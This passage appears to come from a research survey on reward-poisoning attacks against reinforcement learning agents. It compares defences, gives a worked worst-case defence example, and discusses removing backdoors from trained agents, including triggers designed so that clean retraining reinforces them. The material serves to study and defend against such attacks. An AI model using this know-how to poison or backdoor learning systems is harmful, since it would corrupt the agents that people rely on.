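The protection depends on the simulated attacker resembling the real one. In a further test, the learner chose among five slot machines, again with 40% of rewards altered. The test measured regret, the reward lost over 500 steps by not always choosing the best machine. A transformer trained against attackers that applied a fixed change to each machine's payouts had a regret of 22.8 under such attackers. Against attackers that adapted to its behaviour, its regret rose to 88.1, close to the 97.9 of a transformer with no adversarial training. Training against adaptive attackers reduced regret under those attackers to 37.1 but raised regret on clean rewards from 13.8 to 21.3. Training against random changes helped in many cases, but much less than training against a strong attacker.

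### Tests against weak attacks

Xu and colleagues warned that researchers had tested defences against weak attacks, such as flipping the signs of rewards. Even an undefended SAC agent withstood limited sign flipping in their Hopper test, so surviving such an attack is weak evidence that a defence works.

Some methods do not assume a strategic attacker. *Reinforcement Learning With Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) describes reward errors with a confusion matrix, which lists how often each true reward turns into each observed one. If a faulty sensor swaps +1 and −1 on 20% of steps, the average observed reward is 0.6 times the true one. Dividing the observed rewards by 0.6 corrects this but also magnifies the noise. The correction would fail against the adaptive target attack, whose false rewards depend on the agent's action.

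Later tests have only partly answered the warning. Tashman and Cherkaoui used sign flipping in their test, and no defence, including their own, has been tested against their stronger attack in *When Critics Disagree*. The attackers that trained against the transformers were stronger, but they had no target policy. Ma and colleagues ran a federated version of VA2C-P, but only against plain averaging, and PPO's rewards stayed close to their clean level. They attribute this to VA2C-P having to restart its critic too often in federated training, so the result is weak evidence that averaging would stop the attack elsewhere. None of these studies tested a defence against the adaptive target attack, or against VA2C-P on a single learner.

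### Why tabular guarantees do not carry over

Stronger guarantees exist for small environments. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* assumes an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible while making the target policy better than every other policy by a set margin. The defender sees only the poisoned rewards and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over all the true rewards that the attacker could have started from.

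Suppose two actions have observed rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the defender knows that the attacker alters rewards only until its target action leads by 0.1. The observed gap matches that margin, so the rewards may have been poisoned. The smallest attack raises the target action's reward and lowers the other's by the same amount x, so the true rewards are 1.0 − x and 0.9 + x, where x is unknown. A defender who picks each action half the time earns 0.95 on average whatever x is. If x is 0.5, a learner that trusts the observed rewards picks the first action and earns only 0.5. If nobody has altered the rewards, the defender earns 0.05 less than it would by always picking the first action. If the observed gap were 0.3, the defender could trust the rewards, because this attacker would have stopped at 0.1.

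This reasoning is hard to apply to a neural agent. In a large environment, the defender cannot list every state and every possible true reward function. A network's value estimates may also be too noisy to show whether two policies differ by exactly the attacker's margin. The attacks on deep learners also do not produce this exact margin. The adaptive target attack usually applies a much larger penalty than necessary, and VA2C-P chooses new changes for each rollout instead of keeping one altered reward function.

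A defender who drops the assumptions about the attacker can lose the guarantee. In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (2023), Nika, Singla and Radanovic study an attacker who learns how the defence behaves. They prove that defences which ignore the attack's structure and the poisoned rewards can fall further behind, at a constant rate, a defender who always chooses the best setting in hindsight.

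### Removing a backdoor after training

A defender who receives a trained agent may have to look for a backdoor without seeing the rewards used in training. Kiourti and colleagues found that existing defences against backdoors in image classifiers were not effective for reinforcement learning agents. Further training on clean data might not help, since Cui and colleagues designed their trigger so that ordinary training would reinforce the backdoor. Even retraining the model from scratch can leave a backdoor in place if the flaw lies outside the network's weights. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues describe one planted through a flawed component of the system.
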